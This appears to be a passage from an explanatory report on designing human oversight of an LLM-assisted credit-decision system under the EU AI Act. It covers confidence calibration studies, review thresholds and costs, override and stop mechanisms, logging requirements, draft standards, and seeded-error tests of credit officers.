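Here c is the coverage, a is the share of automatic decisions that are right, and aₕ is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. One study tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. Each system searched a patient's record, applied a medical standard and stated its confidence in the verdict. Two systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one had to send 39.2% of cases to people. The other had to send only 29.6%, because its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

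Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, and no choice of threshold could push reliability above that figure. They also calculated the share of cases reviewers had to resolve for each system to meet the target, which was 68% for one system and 89% for another. A lender should ask a vendor for this number so that it can check an assumption about its officers that would otherwise go unstated.

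Selective prediction does not by itself determine where the threshold should be. That depends on costs. For a recommendation that is wrong with probability p:

cost without review = pL

cost with review = k + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fM

L is the cost of an error that takes effect and k the cost of a review. The officer's detection rate is d, the false override rate is f, and M is the cost of overriding a correct recommendation. Review is the cheaper option when:

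p > (k + fM) / (dL + fM)

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of this condition for content moderation. It assumes that a reviewer corrects every error and never makes a correct output wrong, so d is 1, f is 0, and the condition becomes p > k/L. That assumption is too optimistic for credit decisions.

Suppose a sixteen-minute review costs €12, a wrong decision costs €2,000, and officers wrongly override 5% of correct recommendations at a cost of €200 each. Review by a perfect officer would save money when a recommendation had more than a 0.6% chance of being wrong. That threshold rises to 1.8% if officers catch 60% of wrong recommendations, and to 5.4% if they catch 20%. The average decline has a 3.6% chance of being wrong (90 in 2,500), and the average approval 0.3%. Reviewing every decline therefore saves money if officers catch 60% of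 errors, but not if they catch 20%.

The result is very sensitive to L. A lender that counts only its own lost profit on a wrongly declined loan, say €300, would get a limit of nearly 12% at the 60% detection rate and conclude that it should not review declines. Article 14 aims to protect the applicant, so L has to include the applicant's own loss from the error. No formula gives that figure, and a senior person should have to sign off on it.

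The burden of sending a case to a reviewer also changes from day to day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models reviewers as a queue, so each added case is a greater burden when many are already waiting. When the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the system slow down, pause low-priority work or add reviewers. For a lender, that means letting decline letters go out a day late. Raising the threshold for review would also clear the queue, but it would disadvantage the applicants whose cases no longer qualified.

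### Is the models' confidence good enough?

Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the recommendations with 90% confidence are right. For choosing which applications a person reviews, it matters more that right recommendations have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

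On general questions, the best models now predict whether their answers are right about as well as a person does. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them on the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and the one human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing and stating 25% confidence each time.

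Good calibration on such questions may not carry over to casework. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for best calibration on them, but in Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits, its confidence scores were the worst of 16 systems at separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Its AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.71 for the best system, and it used only five different confidence values. Accuracy had almost no correlation with AUROC across the 16 systems.

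Suppose the invented lender sent officers the 2,500 cases with the lowest confidence scores instead of the 2,500 declines. If the scores follow a bell curve for both right and wrong recommendations, officers would see roughly 62 of the 115 errors at an AUROC of 0.71 and roughly 37 at 0.56. Under the assumed split, they would see 90 by reviewing the declines.

Results from finance are also discouraging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Some questions required finding the version of a mandate that was in force on a certain date. When the folder also contained irrelevant files, the models stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. A provisional rescoring, which accepted some answers the first grader had rejected, lowered this to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol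 typically stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's accuracy was closer to its stated confidence. The test is small, but the task is much like a credit officer's.

Confidence is least reliable for omission errors. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that small open models were well calibrated when one of ten passages supported the answer, but strongly overconfident when none did. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested small models and found that confidence stayed about as high when passages contradicted each other, and rose when irrelevant passages were added to the right one.

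*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model instructed to answer only from its passages abstained in all 147 runs when given three that were true but off-topic. A complete search failure may therefore be noticeable because the model abstains. But the superseded parental leave clause is on topic, so nothing in it would prompt the model to abstain.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that a method based on how often a model's answers agree across several runs picked out correct answers better than the model's stated confidence did. Joren and colleagues combined confidence with a rating of whether the passages were sufficient, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%. Both methods would still let the parental leave case through, because the model would give the same answer each time and the old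 clause counts as sufficient.

Bachar and colleagues' system also records whether the model's uncertainty comes from missing evidence or a gap in the policy. A lender could send cases with missing evidence to a credit officer and cases with a policy gap to the credit-policy owner. This distinction is useful even if the confidence values are poor. On present evidence, a lender can use uncertainty to add cases to the review queue, but should not use high confidence to remove declines from it.

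Uncertainty flags may also affect some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses consumer credit under UK equality law, using scenarios rather than an experiment. Applicants from groups with thin or incomplete credit histories tend to get less certain predictions, so they are more likely to wait for a manual review and to depend on which officer handles the file. Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding uncertain predictions, so that the officer decides unaided, with showing them alongside a warning. They consider the warning legally safer because everyone stays in the same process, but they do not claim that it leads to better decisions. An officer might read "uncertain" as a reason to refuse somebody the model had rated a good risk. A lender can check its own records for uneven effects by comparing how often it flags different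 groups and how long the flagged applicants wait.

### Before the output, before the decision, or after a complaint

| Moment of review | Independence from the system | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the officer sees the output | High | Hours or days | A full assessment, or about a minute for a first view |
| After the officer sees it, before it takes effect | Lower, because the officer has read the system's argument | Hours or days | About 12 to 16 minutes a case |
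| After the applicant complains | High only if the reviewer starts afresh | Often weeks | High per case, but few cases |

Baum and Laux distinguish where a person sits in the process from how that person forms a judgement. An officer whose signature is required may still see the case entirely through the system's summary. Asking the officer for a judgement before showing the system's output addresses this, and Green and Chen's experiments suggest that it is worth the extra time.

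Having a person fully assess every case without seeing the output costs too much, but the lender can do it for a few randomly chosen cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, partly so that they keep their skills. Random selection also avoids the problem that Sargeant and colleagues describe, because the model's uncertainty does not determine which applicants a person assesses without the output.

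For review after the output, the designer has to choose what happens if nobody acts. If the lender sends declines automatically after 24 hours unless an officer objects, some will go out unreviewed in a busy week. Requiring an officer's signature prevents this, but the letters will go out late when officers are busy. For declines, a required signature is the better choice. For approvals, it is more reasonable to proceed unless an officer objects, since most approvals are right and the applicants are waiting for their money.

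The lender can also hold a day's declines and review them together. Baum and Laux treat this as equivalent to reviewing each case in time, because none of the declines has taken effect yet. An officer who sees two or three parental leave declines side by side may also wonder why they all fail on income.

Review after a complaint comes last and reaches the fewest people. Consumer credit law requires the lender to offer it anyway, and it can reveal errors that no earlier check can find, because the deciding fact is not in the file:

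- The application form had no field for parental leave, and the bank statements show only a drop in income.
- The credit bureau lists a debt that belongs to someone with the same name.
- The applicant's employer tops up her benefit, but pays the money into an account at another bank.

Even an officer with unlimited time and a perfect policy manual would get these cases wrong. The applicant can point out the error only if she knows what the lender assumed about her, so a decline letter that mentions only "affordability" will produce few useful complaints, while one that states "We counted an income of €1,500 a month" gives her a figure to correct. Complaints will rarely reveal wrongful approvals, because people seldom complain about getting a loan.

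Complaints can also expose a fault that affects many applicants. Suppose 5% of wrongly declined applicants complain. The lender then hears from only four or five of the 90 each month, so complaints do little for the rest. But if the old clause causes forty wrongful declines, the chance that at least one of those applicants complains is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. That complaint is far more useful if the reviewer identifies the clause that caused the error and searches for other declines that cite it. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), which summarises a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, similarly advises organisations to repair the cause when appeals repeatedly succeed, as well as correcting the individual decisions.

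### Spending 667 hours a month

With 667 hours, or about 40,000 minutes, the lender can afford either of the first two plans below. The third, a repair to the document collection, takes a few hours once. The detection rates are assumptions:

| Plan | Errors officers could see | Detection rate | Errors prevented | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes on all 10,000 cases | 115 | 20% | 23 | 92 |
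| Sixteen minutes on the 2,500 declines | 90 | 60% | 54 | 61 |
| Repairing one stale document | – | – | Up to 50 | 65 or more |

The second plan leaves 61 errors. Officers missed 36 of them during review, and the other 25 are wrongful approvals that nobody reviewed.

If one document caused all 50 retrieval misses, the repair would remove about 47 errors, because about three of the repaired cases would fail at a later step. If the document affected only the 40 parental leave applicants, the repair would remove about 37.

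Giving only declines the longer review catches more errors than a quick look at everything as long as the quick look's detection rate is less than 78% of the longer review's, because 90 of the 115 errors are declines. If a sixteen-minute review catches 60% of errors, a four-minute look would have to catch at least 47% to do better. That seems unlikely, though the first minutes of a check probably achieve the most. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time AI saves, reports a test in which a Claude model checked drafts with planted errors and caught 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Going from one look-up to three raised detection by only half, but the single look-up still caught just two-thirds as many errors as three did, below the 78% it would need. The test used AI reviewers and 25 faulty drafts at each level, so officers may behave differently.

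The choice also depends on how the errors split between declines and approvals. At detection rates of 20% and 60%, reviewing only declines is better if at least 39 of the 115 errors are wrongful declines. A lender whose system's errors are mostly wrongful approvals should not use this plan, and it can find this out only by sampling its approvals.

The weakest assumption is that officers catch 60% of wrongful declines. Detection rates measured in other settings suggested 17–46% for this mix of errors. At those rates, spending sixteen minutes on each decline would prevent between 15 and 41 errors, fewer than the 47 prevented by the repair. The repair prevents more errors than the review whenever officers catch less than about 52% of wrongful declines. If the repair helps only the 37 parental leave applicants, that threshold falls to about 41%. Repairing a document that affects ten applicants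 a month would prevent about nine errors, and a review of declines would nearly always prevent more. The lender should still make the repair because it takes so little work.

Combining the repair with a review of declines leaves fewer errors than either measure alone. About 68 errors remain after the repair. If the same proportion are declines, officers who catch 60% of those would prevent another 32, leaving 36 errors, compared with 61 from reviewing declines alone. The detection rate might also rise, because a larger share of the remaining errors would be misapplied clauses, which an officer can see on the screen.

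The lender could also cut each decline review from sixteen minutes to twelve and use the 167 hours saved to review a random sample of approvals. At twelve minutes each, officers could review about 835 approvals. The sample would contain two or three of the 25 wrongful approvals, and officers would catch one or two of them. If the shorter reviews lowered detection on declines by more than two percentage points, the lender would catch slightly fewer errors overall, but the sample would still give it a first estimate of how many wrongful approvals it makes.

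## Overriding, stopping and testing whether the oversight works

Spending sixteen minutes reviewing each proposed decline would prevent about 54 of the invented lender's errors a month, but only if officers catch 60% of the wrongful declines and can change the result. The lender can give officers that power itself, but it has to measure how many of the wrongful declines they catch.

### What makes an override real

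The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, lists about forty features of effective oversight. The EDPS wrote it as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and says it is not a formal compliance test, but most of it applies just as well to a bank.

One item is a task description that explicitly includes the power to override the system. A credit officer's task description should also say that an approval needs only the officer's signature to take effect, up to the loan amount that officer may normally approve.

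The EDPS also recommends a formal way to settle disagreements, including those between a person and a system with high confidence, with escalation to senior management where necessary. It is better for lenders to let the officer choose whether to escalate. Confidence is least reliable when the governing clause is missing, so sending every disagreement with a high-confidence output to a manager would weaken officers' authority where they need it most.

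Officers also need time. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight work and breaks after demanding decisions. At sixteen minutes a file, an officer working eight hours without a break could finish 30 files. With a more realistic quota of 25 a day, the lender would need nearly five officers to review 2,500 declines a month, but it has only four.

The lender must not penalise officers for disagreeing with the system. Officers rightly overturn 54 declines each month, and if 8% of ordinary borrowers default, about four of those 54 applicants will default too. Those defaults do not show that the overrides were wrong, so the lender should leave them out of officers' performance reviews and judge the overrides by the reasons officers recorded at the time.

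The officer also needs to be able to correct the input and run the case again. In the parental leave case, both the income figure in the scoring system and the clause that the language model received need correcting. If the officer changes only the income figure, the model may still apply the three-month rule and recommend a decline. With both corrected, the instalment is within the limit. The officer should be able to approve the loan even if the second run also recommends a decline, because otherwise the officer could approve only the loans that the system recommends approving. Some officers may rerun a case until they get the answer they want, so the software should keep every run and require a source for each changed figure.

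An override helps only the applicant whose decision is changed. To help others affected by the same error, the officer records which clause was wrong or missing, and the software counts these reports. Suppose the credit-policy owner must examine a clause within a day of its third report in a month. If officers caught 35% of the forty parental leave errors, they would file about 14 reports a month, and the third would come in the first week or so. The owner then repairs the clause or asks an engineer to change the search settings, and the lender reopens earlier declines that cite the clause.

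The EDPS also recommends using users' feedback in retraining or system updates. Updating the collection is safer here than training the model on overrides, which could teach it officers' own preferences about applicants. The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly should not be in production until it is fixed.

### What the stop button stops

The stop function in Article 14(4)(e) has to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. A single switch for the whole pipeline would be a poor design, because people would hesitate to halt 10,000 applications over one suspicious clause. The invented lender could have three levels:

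| What halts | Who decides whether the halt continues | What happens to pending applicants |
|---|---|---|
| One document | Credit-policy owner | Declines that cite it wait, and so do applications that need the clause replacing it |
| The RAG layer | Credit risk manager | No decline goes out until an officer has checked it against the manual |
| All automated decisions | Senior manager on call | Applications keep their original dates, and officers decide the urgent ones by hand |

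The EDPS wants operators themselves to have "stop-the-line" authority over the whole system, without risk of reprisal. A lender may prefer not to give that power to people who handle individual cases. It can accommodate both positions by letting any credit officer start a halt at any level and having the person listed in the table confirm or lift it within a few hours.

If the lender withdraws the old parental leave clause, it also has to hold all parental leave applications until someone has repaired the current clause. The search still returns only half of that clause, so the language model may guess the number of months.

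Stopping the RAG layer leaves the scoring system running. Relying on the score alone would be unsafe, because in the parental leave case the score also uses three months of income, so the decline would go out without even a flawed policy check. Holding declines protects applicants but creates a queue. About 120 proposed declines arrive each working day. Without the RAG layer's screen, a review might take 24 minutes, so four officers would finish about 80 a day, and after a week about 200 applicants would be waiting. If all automated decisions stopped, the queue would grow by about 400 a day. The lender should decide in advance how long applicants can wait, what it will tell them and where it can find more officers.

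In their guiding questions for recruitment systems, Punzi and colleagues also ask what happens to cases the system processed before the halt. If the old clause had been wrong for three months, about 120 people on parental leave would already have received a decision. The safe state has to include a search for those cases, or the halt will protect only later applicants.

Restarting the RAG layer should be harder than stopping it. Before it resumes, the credit risk manager could rerun the retrieval test and a few dozen recent cases. The lender should also rehearse a halt once or twice a year and measure the time between the officer's click and the last letter held back, because a halt that takes effect after the nightly mailing has left does little for that day's applicants.

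### What to log

To reconstruct a review, an investigator needs to know both what the system did and what the officer could see:

| Record | What it shows in the parental leave case |
|---|---|
| Input data and search query | The query asked about income over the last three months |
| All 50 candidate passages, with similarity scores | The old clause ranked first, and the 24-month rule was missing |
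| Reranking scores and the five passages kept | The reranker dropped the other half of the current clause |
| Document versions and dates | The cited clause was no longer in force |
| Versions of the models, prompt and settings | The software had not changed, so the new manual was the likelier cause |
| Output | A decline that cited the old clause |
| What the reviewer saw and opened | The officer opened the clause, but the screen showed no date |
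| Time spent | Three minutes |
| Action and reason | Confirmed, "instalment above limit" |

The list of 50 candidates shows that the 24-month rule was missing but not that it ranked 61st. An engineer has to repeat the search on the index as it stood that day to find the rank, so the lender also needs dated copies of the index. The time record can overstate how long an officer spent reviewing a file, since the file can stay open while the officer is on the telephone.

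Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation. The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, explains that traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be detailed enough for an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

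That definition concerns the system, not the person reviewing its output. The draft's table of contents mentions people involved in review only under remote biometric identification. A lender could therefore log everything the definition covers and still be unable to show whether its officer had a fair chance of noticing the old clause. The last three rows of the table are mainly evidence for Articles 14 and 26 and for disputes over who made the decision.

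The draft's definition of an event is more helpful because it includes an expected change that does not occur. When the lender replaced the three-month rule with the 24-month rule, approvals among people on parental leave should have risen. If they did not rise, the lender had evidence of a fault without reading any individual files.

Where harm is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. A wrongly refused loan could count as irreversible harm if a family lost a flat because of it, though a lender could argue that the refusal can be reversed. The six-month minimum in Article 26 may also be too short for wrongful approvals, which can take longer to discover.

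If the language model comes from another company, the lender also has to record which version answered each request. Punzi and colleagues point out that the Act entitles the builder of a high-risk system to only fairly general documentation from the model's supplier, even though the builder remains responsible for compliance. They look to contracts to fill the gap. For logging, the contract should at least require the supplier to include a version identifier with every response.

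These logs hold applicants' financial data and a detailed record of how employees work. The lender should restrict access to the logs, protect them against alteration and agree with staff on how they will be used. If managers use the time records to find slow officers, officers will spend less time on each review.

### The draft standards and the presumption of conformity

The standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. Serbia's standards institute listed it in March 2026 as "Transparency and human oversight", but the drafters have since moved transparency to a separate part. In July 2026, the Luxembourg data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026) listed logging as part 1, transparency as part 2 and human oversight as part 3, all still under development. Part 3 then went out for public comment.

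Part 1 reached the same stage on 28 May and is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk duties apply. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that Part 1 builds on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. The international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the Act.

The European standards bodies had hoped to be faster. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they decided in October 2025 to aim for the end of 2026 and to skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version, so the first edition of a standard could contain faults that commenters had already pointed out.

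A finished standard changes a provider's legal position only after the European Commission is satisfied that it fits the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the corresponding requirements, and they have to prove otherwise if they disagree. Without that presumption, the provider has to show that its own approach is adequate.

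Under the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. A lender that followed part 3 could benefit under Article 14, but would still have to show under Article 26 that its officers have competence and authority. The presumption would not help with the GDPR or consumer credit law either. An authority can also rebut it, and could start with test results showing that officers miss most planted errors.

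Until the reference appears, the lender can use the drafts as a guide to likely expectations. DIN's table of contents for part 3 has headings on the time available to react and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The lender can prepare for both by measuring how long its halts take and recording why it holds declines but lets approvals proceed.

### Measuring detection with seeded errors

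A seeded error is a case with a known mistake, placed among real cases to measure how often reviewers notice. If the lender seeds 60 wrongful declines over three months and officers catch 36, the detection rate is 60%. The Wilson interval, also used for the retrieval tests, runs from about 47% to 71%, so officers could be preventing between 43 and 64 of the 90 wrongful declines a month. The lender would need about 370 seeded errors to narrow the margin to about five points either way, which would take a year and a half at this rate.

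The result also depends on which errors the lender plants. Suppose 30 of the 60 misapplied the right clause and officers caught 25 of those, while the other 30 were omission errors and officers caught only 11. In the lender's real mix of 27 generation errors and 88 omission errors, the same officers would catch:

(27 × 25/30 + 88 × 11/30) / 115 ≈ 48%

The lender should therefore report the two rates separately, because the average is easy to inflate by planting visible mistakes, such as wrong sums.

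The test also needs correct declines, to measure the false override rate. Suppose officers wrongly override 3 of 60 correct declines, or 5%. The real caseload has about 2,410 correct declines a month, so they would override about 120 of them, more than twice the 54 wrongful declines they catch. Some of these applicants would get loans they cannot afford. It would therefore be sensible for a second person to quickly review each overridden decline, as long as they check the reason against the policy and do not simply restore the system's answer.

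Seeded errors work only where there is a right answer, as in the parental leave case. Fairness is harder to test because it has several definitions, and Langer and colleagues note that no system can satisfy them all at once. They also suggest that people who oversee credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning, whereas overseers of driverless cars need sustained vigilance. Credit officers with hundreds of similar files probably need both the training and the vigilance.

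### Why the override rate says little

Officers who catch 60% of the wrongful declines and mistakenly override 5% of the correct ones will override about 174 of 2,500 cases, or 7%. Officers who overrode 7% of the cases at random would have the same override rate but catch only about six wrongful declines. The rate can also fall because the lender has repaired the collection and removed many of the wrongful declines, leaving equally careful officers fewer to override.

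The EDPS sensibly lists override frequency and error detection as separate indicators. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because officers could meet it by rejecting files they had not read.

Unlike seeding, independent re-review can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. A second person decides the case from the application and the current manual, without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. The EDPS gives 10% of logs as an example sampling rate and wants the sample to include different kinds of outcome. For this lender, 10% would be 1,000 cases a month. At 24 minutes each, they would take 400 hours, well over half of the time its officers have.

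A sample of 100 takes less time to review, at 40 hours, and could consist of 40 overrides, 40 confirmed declines and 20 approvals. It will provide a good deal of information about the overrides but little about missed errors. If officers miss 36 wrongful declines among more than 2,300 that they confirm, a sample of 40 confirmed declines will usually contain none or one. The main reason for seeding is that real errors are too rare to measure detection without reviewing a large sample.

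The lender also has to compare final outcomes by applicant group, since officers can introduce a disparity that the software did not have. Suppose women and men each receive 1,250 of the proposed declines, and officers override 70 for women and 104 for men. For two separate groups, a standard test is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the override rates for men and women (8.3% and 5.6%), p is the combined rate (7%), and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The result is about 2.7, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

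The gap may exist because officers treat women worse or because the men's declines contained more errors. Seeding can separate the two explanations. The lender gives copies of the same faulty file to different officers, with a woman's name on half the copies and a man's on the other half. If officers still catch the error more often for men, differences in the files cannot be the reason.

### Seeding without harming applicants or staff

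Seeding deceives employees, if only mildly. The lender should tell officers that test cases exist and how it uses the results, and conceal only which cases are tests. It should use individual results for training and not for discipline, at least while each officer has seen only a few seeded errors, because an officer who misses three out of five may have been unlucky.

Test cases also take officers' time away from real applications. Sixty faulty files and sixty correct ones, at sixteen minutes each, take 32 hours over three months, or just under 2% of the officers' time. The EDPS recommends regularly injecting anomalies, partly to keep operators vigilant, but only where this does not impair their performance or affect individuals. It also wants the organisation to record how accurately and quickly operators respond to each one. If officers are more vigilant because they know tests are running,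 their detection rate may fall below the measured rate once the lender stops testing.

To keep seeded cases away from real applicants, the lender can follow a few rules:

- It invents the applicants and never plants a mistake in a real application.
- It runs test cases against a separate copy of the document collection, because a false clause in the live one could reach anyone.
- It gives each test case a hidden marker, and the software that sends letters, pays out loans and queries credit bureaus rejects anything with that marker.
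- It keeps test cases out of the statistics and out of any data used to tune the model.

The software could also make the opposite mistake and mark a real application as a test, leaving the applicant waiting for a decision that never comes. Once a day, somebody outside the test team should compare the list of test cases with the list of applications the software has marked as tests.

### Checklists and experiments

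A checklist is much cheaper than all this. The table below applies eight of the EDPS's items to the invented lender as it was before it found the old clause:

| EDPS item | Does the lender have it? | Would it have exposed the old clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Task description includes overrides | Yes | No, the officer saw no reason to override |
| Decisions traceable to their grounds | Yes | No, the old clause is a traceable ground |
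| Confidence scores on the screen | Yes | No, and a high score could reassure the officer |
| Records and analysis of all overrides | Yes | Only after an officer had overridden such a case |
| Accessible appeals | Yes | Probably, once one of the forty applicants complained |
| Periodic tests of officers without the system | No | Probably, if officers used the current manual |
| Regular anomaly injections | No | Only if an officer traced a similar planted error back to the collection |
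| Sampling of decision logs | No | Probably, since a 10% sample would include about four such cases |

The lender has five of the eight items, and of these only the appeals would have been likely to reveal the problem, after the harm was done. The three it lacks would require somebody to check the officers' work. None of the EDPS's roughly forty items concerns whether the documents behind a recommendation are current. That omission is fair in a list about human oversight, which the EDPS says is no substitute for sound system design, but a lender using RAG has to add this item to its own list.

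Punzi and colleagues offer a more probing checklist, with 94 items and 488 guiding questions on Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's technical documentation. They wrote it for recruitment systems that use another company's language model, but many of the questions also apply to credit. They suggest, for example, that the documentation describe how the interface alerts people to information it hides by default, such as candidates the system has removed from a list. In credit, the equivalent is the 45 passages that the reranker dropped. They also ask which tests or drills demonstrate that overseers can detect anomalies and override or stop the system. A lender can answer that question with a test result, such as 36 out of 60, but not with a policy document.

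The instrument is designed for a language model that has not been trained further, so a bank that tunes its model on past decisions has to add questions. It covers the provider's duties but leaves out most of the deployer's. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested it with users, so nobody knows whether teams that work through its 488 questions build better oversight.

Langer and colleagues suggest using an empirical test when a checklist is inconclusive. That would be too late for the invented lender, because its checklist results are clear and favourable for the override button, the training and the job descriptions, even though officers miss most omission errors. A small seeded test should be routine from the start, and a surprising result can prompt a larger one.

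The lender can also use these cases to improve the design. Langer and colleagues mention experiments that compare forms of oversight, and the lender could run such an experiment by showing version dates to only half its officers. With 30 seeded errors for each screen, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points in the share of errors caught could easily be chance, so a small lender may have to pool results over several quarters or with other banks.

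The EDPS recommends re-evaluating the oversight arrangements whenever the system is updated, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. The lender should therefore repeat the seeded-case tests after introducing a new language model, a new reranker or a redesigned screen. It should also repeat them after a large change in credit policy, since officers who know the old rule by heart are the most likely to accept an output that still relies on it.
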